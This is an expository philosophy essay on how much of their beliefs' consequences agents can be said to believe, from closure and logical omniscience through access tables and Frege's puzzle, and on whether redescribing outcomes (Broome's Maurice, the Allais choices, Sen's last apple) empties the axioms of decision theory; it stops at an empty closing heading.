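Dennett (1971) had already argued in *Intentional Systems* that it is a mistake to look for a boundary between attributing none of a belief's consequences to an agent and attributing all of them. He considers how we predict what something will do by attributing beliefs and desires to it. If a mouse can see a cat to the left and cheese to the right, we expect it to go right. To predict this, we have to assume that the mouse can conclude "I had better not go left" from "there is a cat to the left" and "if there is a cat to the left, I had better not go left". If we attributed beliefs to it but none of their consequences, we couldn't rule out its walking up to the cat.

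So an agent must draw some inferences, though no real agent draws them all. Dennett asks what could justify choosing some intermediate set of inferences as the one belief requires, whether for earthlings or for ten-year-old girls. He compares this to adding an Official Tolerance Rule to chess, which would make a game legal if it had no more than a certain number of illegal moves. If the members of a chess club averaged three undetected illegal moves per game, we would say they were playing chess badly, not that they were playing a different game that permits three. Similarly, a person who denies a consequence of her own beliefs is open to criticism, even if most people miss consequences of that kind.

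This is convincing as an argument against building people's mistakes into the standard for judging them. But Hempel's difficulty was about explanation, which requires knowing which mistakes a particular person made. Dennett says that to predict these in detail, we should stop talking about beliefs and study how the person or machine works inside. That is reasonable advice for someone who has a chess program's code, but a historian can't examine Bismarck's brain. Dennett also allows a more modest remedy, which is to attribute an inference to a creature only on the subjects where it draws that inference. He warns that each such exception makes predictions more cumbersome, but a historian may need only a few.

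### Closure as a commitment

In *Are Full Beliefs an Abstraction from Credal States?* (1999), the philosopher Isaac Levi keeps closure but applies it to a person's commitments. He says that her firm convictions commit her to believing all their consequences. She may fail to meet these commitments because of poor memory, limited powers of calculation or emotional disturbance, but she still has them, and as a rational agent she is obliged to take steps to improve.

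On this account, "Jones believes that Bill is Joe's father" can mean three things. Jones may be committed to believing it. He may have some of the dispositions that go with believing it, so that he would say yes if asked, or would invite Joe to a party for all of Bill's children. Or he may actually have done such things. These distinctions help describe the tired woman who sets off towards a bridge she had read was closed. She is committed to believing that the bridge is closed, and she would say so if asked, but she isn't acting on that belief when she drives towards it. A critic can hold her to the commitment without supposing that she was thinking about the closure at the time.

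If we know a person's firm convictions, Levi's commitments therefore determine exactly which beliefs count when we use "rational" normatively. They don't explain what moved her to act. Nobody could meet all of these commitments, since there are infinitely many, and most of them concern things like *Hamlet* and Dickens. Levi's requirement is less absurd than it sounds because a person only has to take steps towards doing better. But the requirement doesn't determine which of her unmet commitments deserve her time.

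Closure is also plausible only for very firm convictions. In a lottery with a thousand tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 99.9% chance of losing. If that is enough for belief, a person may believe of each ticket that it will lose. By closure, she also believes that all of them will lose, although she knows that one will win. Henry Kyburg, who devised this puzzle, responded by giving up closure. Levi recounts in *Deductive closure* (2012) that he and Kyburg disagreed about whether closure applies to full beliefs.

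Levi avoids the contradiction by restricting closure to full belief, in which a person no longer treats the alternative as a serious possibility. Since any ticket might win, she doesn't fully believe of any ticket that it will lose. For Levi, even a probability of 1 isn't enough for full belief. If someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, the probability that she will eventually stop is 1, because the chance of an unbroken run of tails shrinks towards zero as the tosses continue. But the coin might land tails for ever, so she should not fully believe that she will stop. The drawback of this solution is that closure doesn't apply to many of the beliefs people act on. Clara, for example, believes that it will probably rain, but she doesn't fully believe that it will.

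### Possible worlds and logical omniscience

Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis represent beliefs without using sentences. A possible world is a complete way that things might be, and a person's belief state is the set of worlds that her beliefs leave open. In Ann's case, it may or may not be Sunday and the library may be open or shut, which gives four kinds of world. Her belief that it is Sunday rules out the two kinds in which it is not. Her belief that the library is shut on Sundays rules out the kind in which it is Sunday and the library is open. In the only worlds left, it is Sunday and the library is shut, so Ann already believes that the library is shut and doesn't need to infer it.

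This suits the idea that beliefs guide action, because a person (or a mouse) can act on information without putting it into words. But it automatically implies closure again, in a stronger form. Mathematical truths hold in every possible world, so on this account everybody believes all of them, and nobody can believe a mathematical falsehood, because it is true in no world. Philosophers call this the problem of logical omniscience. Ordinary thinkers don't know every necessary truth. They also lack what *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* separately calls deductive omniscience, which is knowing everything that follows from one's beliefs.

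Defining beliefs by possible worlds also individuates them very coarsely, because two sentences that are true in exactly the same worlds express the same belief. Hempel's watchman would have to believe both sentences about the alarm and the door, or neither.

Stalnaker replies that people in such cases lack information about language. Someone who seems to doubt that 112 is not divisible by 3 is unsure whether the sentence "112 is not divisible by 3" expresses a necessary truth, but she doesn't doubt the truth itself. Whether the sentence expresses that truth is a fact about words, and it could have been otherwise. Soysal, in *A Metalinguistic and Computational Approach to the Problem of Mathematical Omniscience*, notes that this reply still gives people too much mathematical knowledge if closure holds. The woman may know what the numerals mean and how the sentence is put together. These facts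 entail that the sentence is true, so by closure she already knows that it is. Soysal defends Stalnaker's reply by combining it with a computational model of belief.

The other reply is that a person's mind is divided into fragments. Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo adapt an example from Lewis in which a man called Andy treats Charing Cross Road as running east to west when he travels on foot, and north to south when he arrives by train. No possible world fits both beliefs, so if they were in a single belief set, Andy would be committed to believing everything. If they are in separate fragments, each fragment leaves many worlds open and predicts what he does on one kind of journey. Ann's failure to draw a conclusion can have a similar explanation, if her belief about the day and her belief about opening hours are in different fragments.

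Inside each fragment, though, the person is as omniscient as before. Wolfgang Schwarz finds fragments too crude for another reason. A person can typically combine two or three relevant facts and act on the result, but fails to combine seven or eight. To model someone who can combine any three of eight facts but never more, we could give her a fragment for every set of three. That would take 56 fragments, with each fact in 21 of them. Such a model might fit what she does, but it no longer seems to describe a mind with separate compartments.

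### Information available for a task

Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, propose that we ask what information a person has available for a particular purpose, instead of what information she has. They compare an ordinary phone book with one sorted by number. The two contain the same listings, but only the second is useful to someone who has a number and wants to know whose it is.

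Memory can be like this too. Many people struggle to think of an English word that ends in "mt", although they recognise "dreamt" at once and can spell it. Elga and Rayo describe such people with an access table, which lists situations and the information available in each. Here is a simple one for this case.

| Situation | Information available |
| --- | --- |
| She reads "dreamt" and has to say whether it is an English word | "dreamt" is an English word |
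| Someone asks her to spell "dreamt" | "dreamt" ends in "mt" |
| Someone asks her for an English word ending in "mt" | nothing relevant |

When the answer comes to her, the third row changes. On Elga and Rayo's view, she hasn't acquired new information, because she already had it for other purposes.

A list of beliefs can't explain both her failure to answer the question and her correct spelling. If the list includes "'dreamt' is an English word ending in 'mt'", we would expect her to answer the question, and if it doesn't, her correct spelling is unexplained. Elga and Rayo object to saying that she acquires the belief only when someone gives her the right prompt. They argue that something already in her mind must explain why that prompt works so quickly and the others don't. If we call it a memory that she can recall in some situations and not in others, we are again describing her mind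 by reference to situations.

Their eyewitness example supports the point without involving any difficulty of recall. The witness confidently picks thin, bearded men out of line-ups, but when she works with a police artist, she confidently describes a fat man with no beard. "She is unsure" is wrong, since she never hesitates. "She believes both" is true, but it would also be true of a witness who picked out beardless men and described bearded ones. We can distinguish the two witnesses only by specifying which belief goes with which task.

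Elga and Rayo prefer to attribute a belief to a person when her table predicts enough of the behaviour that we associate with that belief. They reject the simpler rule that she believes whatever appears in at least one row of the table, and another of their examples suggests why. To turn a bicycle right, a rider normally begins by steering slightly left. Competent cyclists do this, but most of them say the opposite when they explain how to turn. Under the simpler rule, a cyclist would believe both that she starts by steering left and that she doesn't. Elga and Rayo don't say how much behaviour the table must predict, so the boundary of ordinary belief stays vague even when the table is exact.

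A theorist has to decide how finely the table divides situations. If being asked for a word on Monday gets a separate row from being asked on Tuesday, the table just lists everything the person would do and explains nothing. With too few rows, it can't distinguish recognising a word from recalling it. Elga and Rayo recommend balancing two aims, covering as many of the person's rational dispositions as possible and describing them systematically. The theorist therefore has to settle a version of the grain question, about tasks, before deciding what is available for a task.

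Access tables also make it harder to criticise people. Elga and Rayo say that a rational agent does what has the highest expected utility given the information in the relevant row. By this test, the tired woman is rational to head for the bridge if her knowledge that it is closed isn't available to her while she drives home by habit. Hempel's consciously rational agent had the same defect. Rayo and Elga partly answer this in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience* by applying expected utility to the choice of what to think about next. In their theory, obvious logical information becomes available as a person's attention shifts, and rationality often requires her to think in ways that make her state of mind more unified. If the route was worth a few seconds' thought, we can criticise the woman for not stopping to think. She need only be logically competent, which is much less than Levi requires.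 But if nothing prompted her to think about the route, it isn't clear that she had the choice.

### Frege's puzzle and Kripke's Pierre

We can state the beliefs of Ann, Cynthia and the woman who can't think of "dreamt" each in one obvious way, but Gottlob Frege showed in 1892 that this isn't true of every belief. The evening star and the morning star are the same planet, Venus. Someone who doesn't know this may believe that the evening star is a planet and doubt that the morning star is one. If a belief consists only of an object and what the person thinks about it, she both believes and doubts the same thing. Frege concluded that each name also has a sense, a way of presenting the object. On his test, two sentences express different thoughts if someone who understands both can rationally accept one while doubting the other.

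In 1979, Saul Kripke raised a problem for any such answer. Pierre grows up in France speaking only French. He hears about a beautiful city called Londres and sincerely says "Londres est jolie". Later he moves to an ugly part of London and learns English from his neighbours, without using a dictionary. He sincerely says "London is not pretty". He doesn't realise that London is Londres, so he has never changed his mind about Londres. The problem is to say whether Pierre believes that London is pretty.

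We normally take what a person sincerely says as evidence of what she believes, and we report a French speaker's beliefs by translating her words. By these practices, Pierre believes both that London is pretty and that it is not. But it would be unfair to call him illogical. He could be an excellent logician and still be unable to discover his mistake by logic, because he lacks a fact about geography.

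Frege's test would count "Londres est jolie" and "London is pretty" as different thoughts for Pierre. He would then not be contradicting himself, but a good translation would misreport what he believes. In Kripke's other example, which doesn't involve translation, Peter hears of a pianist called Paderewski and accepts "Paderewski had musical talent". He later hears of a Polish statesman called Paderewski and, thinking that politicians are rarely musical, says "Paderewski had no musical talent". The pianist and the statesman were the same man. Peter accepts and denies the same English sentence, so even a belief set made of sentences is too coarse to describe him. It would contain a contradiction, and in AGM Peter would therefore believe everything.

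We can explain what Pierre does without answering Kripke's question. If he is tired of his ugly surroundings and sees a French advertisement for holidays in Londres, he may try to buy a ticket to the city he is standing in. We can explain this with an access table that has one row for choices about "Londres" and another for choices about "London". Elga and Rayo regard ways of presenting an object as another means of tying information to the conditions in which someone can use it. But a critic can't avoid the grain question, because Pierre's beliefs are consistent only if we distinguish the two names. She has to decide whether to hold people responsible for contradictions they couldn't have discovered by thinking.

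### Holism and what remains of the boundary

Davidson thought that beliefs depend on one another too closely to be treated, as we have treated them so far, as separate items that a set could include or omit. In 1982 he discussed a dog that chases a cat and barks up an oak tree, apparently believing that the cat went up it. Davidson doubted that the dog could have a belief about a tree unless it had many general beliefs about trees, for example that they grow, need water and can burn. He added that there is no fixed list of what someone must believe to have beliefs about trees. This view, that a belief has its content only because of its place among many others, is a form of holism.

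If holism is right, we cannot count beliefs the way we count books. A child who learns that trees have roots gains a belief, but her earlier beliefs about trees may also have changed a little, and nothing determines whether these are now new beliefs or the old ones. A very strict holist would say that any difference in a person's other beliefs changes the belief. Then a botanist and a five-year-old could never both believe that the cat is up the tree, and generalisations about what people with a certain belief will do would apply to almost nobody. Davidson's point about the missing list supports the weaker view that people need many beliefs in common before they can share one, but that no particular belief is essential. This view lets the botanist and the child agree about the cat, while leaving the number of beliefs that either of them has indefinite. It also fits the case of Cynthia, who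 has one belief about beer or a billion, depending on how we describe her beliefs.

Hempel's principle that rational agents act optimally on their total beliefs therefore doesn't pick out a definite set of beliefs. We can still decide which beliefs to include relative to a norm or a task. A chess teacher who writes down the rules and the position can say exactly what follows from them, and can mark a student down for missing the best move. A spectator who wants to know why the student moved her bishop needs only the information the student could use at the board in the time she had. The teacher's set can include the best move and the spectator's can leave it out without the two disagreeing about what the student believes.

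## How redescribing outcomes can make any choice look rational

A critic can accuse someone of irrationality without knowing everything she believes and wants. He only has to find inconsistent preferences, and the axioms of expected utility theory are conditions for consistency. But an axiom such as transitivity applies only when the same outcome appears in more than one choice, so the critic has to decide when two outcomes are the same. Decision theorists call this the individuation problem, and it is the grain question applied to outcomes. If her defender may distinguish outcomes as finely as he likes, he can defend any choices she makes.

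### Maurice's holidays

John Broome's *Weighing Goods* (1991) describes a man called Maurice. Given a choice between staying at home and visiting Rome, Maurice stays at home, because cities bore him. Between Rome and mountaineering, he chooses Rome, because mountaineering frightens him. But between home and mountaineering, he goes mountaineering, because he thinks staying at home would be cowardly. He doesn't think it cowardly to choose Rome over mountaineering, because he regards that choice as cultured.

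Maurice's explanation makes sense, but his preferences break transitivity. He prefers home to Rome and Rome to mountaineering, so he ought to prefer home to mountaineering, and he doesn't. No utility function fits these preferences either, because home would need a higher utility than Rome, Rome a higher utility than mountaineering, and mountaineering a higher utility than home.

Filipović (2024) explains in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* that the usual solution is to split "home" into two outcomes, staying at home without being a coward and staying at home as a coward. Maurice then prefers, in order, home without cowardice, Rome, mountaineering and home with cowardice. Utilities of 4, 3, 2 and 1 fit all his choices, and his preferences no longer form a cycle.

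Splitting Rome or mountaineering would have removed the cycle just as well. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, imagines Mauricette, who makes the same choices as Maurice for different reasons. She prefers mountaineering to home because she loves skiing, and Rome to mountaineering because she loves the city. But if she goes to Rome when she could have stayed at home, she feels homesick. In her case we should split Rome, even though her choices are the same as Maurice's.

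### The Allais choices

In 1953 the economist Allais published a pair of choices in which many people break a different axiom. The first choice is between options a and b, and the second is between c and d.

| Option | 89% chance | 10% chance | 1% chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a | £1 million | £1 million | £1 million |
| b | £1 million | £5 million | nothing |
| c | nothing | £1 million | £1 million |
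| d | nothing | £5 million | nothing |

People tend to prefer a to b because a makes them rich for certain. They also tend to prefer d to c because neither option is safe and d offers a much larger prize with a slightly smaller chance of winning.

Let u(0), u(1) and u(5) be the utilities of receiving nothing, £1 million and £5 million. If someone who maximises expected utility prefers a to b, then

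u(1) > 0.89u(1) + 0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0)

and subtracting 0.89u(1) from both sides gives

0.11u(1) > 0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0).

If she also prefers d to c, then

0.90u(0) + 0.10u(5) > 0.89u(0) + 0.11u(1)

and subtracting 0.89u(0) from both sides gives

0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0) > 0.11u(1).

This contradicts the earlier result. The derivation assumes nothing about the three utilities, so we can't explain the choices by supposing she is cautious about money or that a fifth million means little to her.

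She breaks Savage's sure-thing principle, the axiom that a preference between two acts should depend only on the states in which their consequences differ. Options a and b have the same consequence in the 89% column, and so do c and d. In the other columns, a is identical to c and b is identical to d, so anyone who prefers a to b should prefer c to d.

Faria (2016), in *Time, Hope, and Independence*, describes how to remove the conflict by redescribing the prizes in row a as "£1 million without having taken a risk", a different outcome from the £1 million in the other rows. Suppose winning nothing has a utility of 0, £1 million has a utility of 10 and £5 million has a utility of 12. Then b has an expected utility of 8.9 + 1.2 = 10.1, c has 1.1 and d has 1.2. If avoiding risk adds 1 to the utility of the £1 million in row a, then a has an expected utility of 11, and the common choices maximise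 expected utility.

We could instead keep the millions as they are and split "nothing" into two outcomes, nothing with regret and nothing without it. A woman who ends up with nothing in row b gave up a guaranteed million, and she may bitterly regret it. On the same figures, a is worth 10 without any bonus for safety, and she prefers it to b if nothing-with-regret is worth less than −10. Both redescriptions fit her choices, though they attribute different concerns to her.

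Faria objects that the first redescription treats certainty as a feature of each prize, when it is a property of option a as a whole and depends on all three columns having the same prize. Faria would prefer a theory that represents such concerns separately from outcomes. But a theorist can still write "without risk" into the description of each prize, and the preferences then satisfy the axioms.

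### A parent with one treat

The economist Peter Diamond argued in 1967 that fairness can also conflict with expected utility theory. In Mark Machina's 1989 version, a mother has one indivisible treat to give to her daughter or her son. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than pick one.

This breaks the independence axiom, von Neumann and Morgenstern's counterpart to the sure-thing principle. If a person is indifferent between two options, independence requires her to be indifferent between two gambles that offer those options with the same probability and otherwise give the same third option. The mother is indifferent between her daughter's getting the treat and her son's getting it, so she should be indifferent between a coin toss that gives it to her daughter on heads and her son on tails and one that gives it to her son either way. The expected utility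 of the first toss is the average of two equal utilities, so it can't be higher than either.

The conflict disappears if we distinguish "my daughter gets the treat because I picked her" from "my daughter gets the treat after a fair toss", and do the same for the mother's other child, her son. If the mother assigns a utility of 5 to each outcome in which she picks and 6 to each outcome in which the coin decides, tossing the coin is worth 6 and picking is worth 5, so she should toss it.

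In Machina's continuation of the story, the daughter wins the toss and the son asks for another, since his mother preferred tossing a coin to giving his sister the treat. The mother refuses because he has already had his chance. Her refusal is reasonable only if she distinguishes winning a toss from being picked, so she was already making this distinction before any theorist needed it to defend an axiom.

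### The last apple

The economist Amartya Sen imagined a dinner guest who can take the last apple in the basket or have nothing. He takes nothing, out of politeness. If there had been two apples, he would have taken one.

The guest violates Chernoff's condition, which the statistician Herman Chernoff proposed in 1954. If someone chooses x and rejects y, he shouldn't switch to y just because other options are added while x is still available. The guest took nothing rather than the only apple, so adding a second apple shouldn't have made him take the first. We can remove the violation by treating "taking the last apple" and "taking an apple and leaving one" as different outcomes.

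*Choice, internal consistency, and rationality* (Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu, 2009) compares cases like this with one that Luce and Raiffa published in 1957. A customer can have steak or fish, and he orders fish. The waiter then remembers that there are also frog's legs and fried snails, and the customer changes his order to steak. He likes steak only from a good kitchen, and in his experience only good restaurants serve frog's legs and snails.

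The customer breaks Chernoff's condition too, but for a different reason. The guest's reason for refusing the apple refers to the menu (the set of options available to him), because an apple is the last one only if there are no others. We can describe what the customer wants, a well-cooked steak, without mentioning the menu, which he uses only to judge how likely he is to get it. If we split "steak" into "steak with frog's legs on the menu" and "steak without", we would treat a change in his beliefs as a difference in what he wants.

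Sen (1993) argued in *Internal Consistency of Choice* that we can't tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the person's objectives, values or norms. The guest's two choices look inconsistent until we learn about his manners. Bhattacharyya and colleagues agree that redescribing the options removes the inconsistency, but they don't think this answers Sen. We still need to know what the guest cares about to tell whether the condition is reasonable for him to meet.

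### The argument that the axioms forbid nothing

Filipović's example, Herb, is less sympathetic than Maurice. Herb's only objective in buying shares is a higher return. He prefers Fiat to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat, because he hates investing in Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen but likes it when the alternative is Renault. These feelings have nothing to do with returns. But we can split Fiat into two options, "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" and "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen". Herb ranks the first above both Renault and Volkswagen and the second below both, so his preferences are now transitive, like Maurice's.

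Broome saw that this generalises, and used it in 1991 to argue that unlimited redescription makes transitivity empty:

1. A theorist may describe outcomes as finely as he likes.
2. For any choices that seem to break an axiom, there is a finer description of the outcomes on which they don't break it.
3. If no choices can break an axiom, it forbids nothing.
4. Therefore, the axioms forbid nothing.

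To establish premise 2, we need a method that works for any choices. We can describe each option x on a person's menu M as the pair (x, M), meaning "x, chosen from M", and assign the pair a utility of 1 if she chooses x from M and 0 if she doesn't. For Maurice, this gives six outcomes instead of three.

| Menu | Utility 1 | Utility 0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| home or Rome | home, when he could go to Rome | Rome, when he could stay at home |
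| Rome or mountaineering | Rome, when he could go mountaineering | mountaineering, when he could go to Rome |
| home or mountaineering | mountaineering, when he could stay at home | home, when he could go mountaineering |

Maurice now chooses the option with the highest utility from every menu. Each outcome is a pair that includes the menu it came from, so no outcome appears on two menus. Choices can violate transitivity or Chernoff's condition only if the same outcome appears on more than one menu, so Maurice's choices cannot violate either.

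With gambles, the description has to include the act as well as the menu. The mother can pick a child or toss the coin, and these options are all on one menu, so naming the menu doesn't distinguish a treat won by a toss from a treat given outright. Suppose we describe each prize by its menu and its act, and assign a utility of 1 to every prize of the chosen act and 0 to every other prize. The chosen act then always has an expected utility of 1, and the others have 0. This works for the mother and for the Allais choices, and a programmer could use a similar method on anything a robot does.

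Bhattacharyya and colleagues also write options as pairs of this kind, but they add a rule for when two pairs count as the same. For the guest, taking an apple from one basket is the same as taking it from another if it is the last apple in both or in neither. If we never treat two different pairs as the same, we get the construction above, and any choices satisfy the axioms. If we treat (x, M) and (x, N) as the same for all menus M and N, we get the original options, and the guest looks inconsistent.

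In *Can a Humean be moderate?*, Broome (1993) challenges a view of rationality that goes back to David Hume, who held that a man could prefer the destruction of the world to a scratch on his finger without going against reason. Extreme Humeans think that no preferences are irrational. Moderate Humeans agree that no single preference is irrational, but think that some combinations are, such as Herb's cycle. Moderate Humeans therefore rely on axioms like transitivity. Broome argues that they can't stop Herb from redescribing his options unless they say that certain differences between outcomes don't justify a preference. They would then be criticising a single preference, which Humeans refuse to do.

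The axioms still apply to some of Maurice's preferences after we split "home". Transitivity requires him to prefer home without cowardice to mountaineering. He could never act on this preference, because staying at home is cowardly whenever he could go mountaineering instead. Broome concludes only that, on a Humean view, rationality doesn't constrain practical preferences at all, meaning the preferences a person could act on.

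Most replies to the argument attack premise 1. Broome proposes counting outcomes as different only if the difference makes it rational to prefer one to the other, while Mamou says that standard decision theory already assumes a description that captures what is relevant to the agent. In another version of Broome's reply, which attacks premise 2, Herb may list two Fiat outcomes but must be indifferent between them. He ranks one at the top and the other at the bottom, so his preferences are still irrational. One could also reject premise 3 by saying that a preference can be irrational even if the person will never have a chance to act on it.

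### Outcomes described too coarsely

Banning redescription would be the simplest way to stop Herb, but then Maurice, the guest and the mother would count as irrational too. Bhattacharyya and colleagues mention a customer who chooses cold salad over hot soup in warm weather and the reverse in cold weather. If the only outcomes are "salad" and "soup", his preference reverses whenever the weather changes, although no one would call him irrational.

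A coarse description can also conceal a moral judgement. A critic who describes the mother's outcomes only by which child gets the treat, and tells her that tossing a coin is irrational, assumes that how the child came to get it shouldn't matter to her. He may have an argument for this, but the independence axiom doesn't provide one, because it doesn't specify how outcomes should be described.

Filipović accepts coarse outcomes but rejects the verdict that Maurice is irrational. He thinks the proposed limits on redescription either allow too many redescriptions or lack a justification. He therefore suggests that we stop splitting outcomes and accept that transitivity is a requirement in only some kinds of decision. Maurice would then break transitivity without being irrational, while Herb could still be irrational for breaking it. Transitivity would still rule out some preferences, but we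 would have to say which decisions it applies to, and that may be as hard as saying which outcomes are different.

### Testing the theory and taking its advice

Economists also treat consistency conditions as hypotheses about how people behave. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory*, expected utility theorists on this interpretation claim at least that we can describe people as if they assigned utilities to consequences. If a theorist may redescribe the consequences after seeing what people choose, no experiment can refute this claim. The psychologist Amos Tversky made this point in *A Critique of Expected Utility Theory* (1975), using the Allais choices as one example. An experiment tests the axioms only together with an interpretation of the consequences.

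This is less serious than it sounds, because a theorist can commit to an interpretation before the experiment. Suppose he thinks people choose a over b because they value certainty, and he uses the figures above. He can then add a 1% chance that the offer is void, whichever option they choose. Option a is no longer certain, so it loses its bonus and is worth 0.99 × 10 = 9.9, while b is worth 0.99 × 10.1, or just under 10. He has to predict that people will switch to b, and if they don't, his interpretation is wrong.

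An observer who thinks the guest is too polite to take the last of anything can predict that he will refuse the last pear. The construction with pairs makes no such predictions. If we offer him a basket with three apples, every outcome on that menu is new, so we can assign the numbers only after he has chosen.

The construction is just as useless for deciding what to do. To find out which option has a utility of 1, a person would have to know which one she was going to choose. But Maurice, unlike an observer trying to explain his choices, can ask himself whether he minds being a coward, and the answer doesn't depend on whether it would make his preferences transitive. If he finds that he doesn't mind, he can't honestly split "home" on that ground, and he has a reason to change one of his preferences.

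The argument shows that the axioms alone don't tell people what to do when their preferences conflict. People may still discover a mistake by noticing the conflict. Savage was at first drawn to the common pattern in the Allais choices, but after setting the options out in a table, he decided that his preference for d over c was an error and reversed it. Someone else could look at the same table and conclude that she cares about certainty and that the table had left it out. Her preferences would then satisfy the sure-thing principle, as Savage's revised preferences do.

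## Principles for deciding when two outcomes differ

Philosophers who want to save the axioms mostly look for a rule that lets Maurice split "home" but stops Herb from splitting "Fiat". The simplest rules limit the kinds of fact that can distinguish outcomes. According to Faria, Allais would distinguish outcomes only by the money they pay, Machina by physical differences that someone could observe, and Sen by anything in the world outside the agent's mind. If only money counts, the common Allais choices violate the sure-thing principle. Machina's and Sen's rules let the mother cite the coin toss but don't let anyone cite regret. They may also fail to stop Herb, because whether Volkswagen shares were on offer is a fact outside his mind.

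### Individuation by justifiers

Broome's rule in *Weighing Goods* is that we should count two outcomes as different if and only if some difference between them, which he calls a justifier, gives us a good reason to prefer one. If it really is cowardly to stay at home when one could go mountaineering, Maurice has a justifier and may treat "home" as two outcomes. Otherwise he must treat it as one, and his preferences are intransitive.

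The other version of the rule lets Herb list two Fiat outcomes but does not let him prefer one to the other without a justifier. Broome calls this a rational requirement of indifference. As Filipović points out, Broome regards the two versions as essentially the same condition.

Without a rule of this kind, Herb can make any choices consistent by dividing outcomes. Either version of the rule is enough to stop him, but moderate Humeans, who ask only that preferences be consistent, can't accept either, because both make a preference between the two Fiat outcomes irrational whatever else Herb prefers. Broome concludes that a moderate Humean must either become an extreme Humean or stop being a Humean.

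His own position requires us to tell which differences are justifiers. He says a fact about an outcome is a justifier if it makes the outcome better or worse. Filipović tests this by changing Maurice's story. Maurice now prefers mountaineering to staying at home because at home he would watch a documentary about mountains, and he would feel silly watching it after refusing to visit some. To decide whether feeling silly is a justifier, we need to know whether it makes staying at home worse. But we can hardly judge that without already deciding whether Maurice may rationally care about it. And if feeling silly counts as a justifier, it's hard to see why Herb's hatred of holding Fiat doesn't.

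Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, trace the difficulty to two senses of "rational". In the thin sense, a preference is rational if it fits what the agent already believes and wants. The dinner guest's preferences are rational in this sense if he follows a rule of politeness. In the thick sense, his concern for politeness must also be justified, so we must ask whether politeness was appropriate at that dinner, and perhaps what justifies politeness at all. Decision theorists mostly use the thin sense, but Broome needs the thick one, because Herb's preferences fit his feelings and would therefore count as rational in the thin sense.

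Broome's rule still gives clear answers in many cases. We can tell without a complete theory of goodness that it doesn't matter whether the serial numbers on a million pounds in banknotes are odd or even. The rule's answers are uncertain where people already disagree about what is worth caring about.

The philosopher James Dreier raises a different objection. A theorist may find a good reason for a set of choices that wasn't the agent's reason. If Maurice never thought about cowardice and failed to notice that his preferences form a cycle, he has made a mistake even though the justifier exists.

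### Asking the agent

Dreier would therefore ask Maurice whether he cares what he is turning down when he stays at home. If he doesn't, his preferences are irrational. If he does, Dreier has a further test. Transitivity still requires Maurice to prefer home without cowardice to mountaineering, although he can never act on that preference. Maurice can imagine the comparison and say which he would like more. If he chooses mountaineering, his preferences are still intransitive.

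This is a good reply to Broome's argument. Maurice can't make his choices consistent just by dividing an outcome, because the division commits him to further preferences that he may not have. Dreier can also criticise Maurice without calling any single preference irrational.

Mamou objects that people whose choices make sense can fail the test. Mauricette makes the same choices as Maurice, but her reason is that she gets homesick in Rome. She prefers skiing to staying at home, so she fails the test on "home". Dreier could test "Rome" as well, but then an agent might have to consider many impossible comparisons before anyone could call her rational. Alanis, another of Mamou's characters, is like Mauricette but enjoys the relief of avoiding homesickness so much that she prefers "home when offered Rome" to skiing. She passes the test on "home", although her feelings about Rome explain her choices.

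Filipović objects that Herb passes too. Herb plausibly does prefer "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" to Volkswagen, since his feelings about Fiat depend on what else he is offered. But Filipović also says that Herb's only objective is a higher return. If so, Herb doesn't care which other shares were on offer, his feelings distract him from what he wants, and a Humean can criticise him. If he does care, he has another objective, and a Humean may have no objection.

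Mamou's own defence of the moderate Humean is that decision theory applies only after someone has described the choice. Savage said that the description should include everything relevant. When textbook writers describe a bet on a coloured ball by its cash prizes, they assume that the agent doesn't also enjoy looking at the ball. Maurice can say that either three or four outcomes capture everything he cares about, but not both. He is irrational if it is three, but not if it is four. On this view, Broome is wrong to expect moderate Humeans to regulate descriptions, because that task belongs to a separate theory of representation.

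Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's experiment about a disease expected to kill 600 people shows what such a theory would have to settle. People usually prefer saving 200 for certain to a one-third chance of saving everyone. They also usually prefer a one-third chance that nobody dies to the certainty that 400 die. The numbers of deaths are the same in both choices, so theorists call these preferences inconsistent. Mamou points out that this assumes people care only about how many live and die, not about the difference between being saved and not dying.

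Separating the two theories clarifies what we are accusing someone of, but it doesn't supply the missing rule for deciding when two outcomes differ. Filipović replies that Herb would list four outcomes if we asked him for everything relevant, because he thinks it very relevant whether Volkswagen is on offer. Mamou admits that an argument against Humeans might still succeed within the theory of representation.

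### Properties that motivate the agent

According to the philosopher Philip Pettit, we want options because of the properties we think they have, so we should distinguish two outcomes only if they differ in some property that the agent wants or wants to avoid. In Mamou's illustration, John wants to see a film tonight, but his mother wants his company and will be disappointed if he goes. Going has a property he wants, which is that he sees a film, and one he wants to avoid, which is that it disappoints his mother.

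Baccelli and Mongin doubt that this is a separate principle. The properties an agent cares about are her reasons for her preferences, so a theorist should distinguish the same outcomes whether he asks about her reasons or about those properties. But properties have the advantage of recurring in new choices, which makes a claim about how finely to distinguish outcomes an empirical hypothesis about what motivates the agent.

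Suppose Maurice values home at 4, Rome at 3 and mountaineering at 2, but staying home is worth 3 less to him when he could go mountaineering, because it would be cowardly. Mauricette values Rome at 3, mountaineering at 2 and home at 1, but Rome is worth 3 less to her when she could stay home, because she would be homesick. These values reproduce their identical choices between pairs of holidays. If we offer them all three holidays at once, home is worth 1 to Maurice, so he goes to Rome, while Rome is worth nothing to Mauricette, so she goes mountaineering. If Maurice stays home instead, we were wrong about what he cares about or how much.

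A theorist who commits to a short list of properties in advance can therefore be wrong, so the axioms are no longer empty when used to explain behaviour. Some properties are harder to get evidence about than others. Baccelli and Mongin think that we can ask the guest about his manners. But someone who makes the Allais choices may not know whether she regards "nothing" as a different outcome in options b and d. She may say that she would regret choosing b, but regret could influence her in several ways, not all of which involve treating "nothing" as two different outcomes.

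The list of properties is less decisive for the normative use. If Herb really dislikes being offered Fiat alongside Volkswagen, that property goes on his list, and his choices then maximise utility. A critic who thinks Herb shouldn't care about it needs a further argument.

### Acts that nobody could perform

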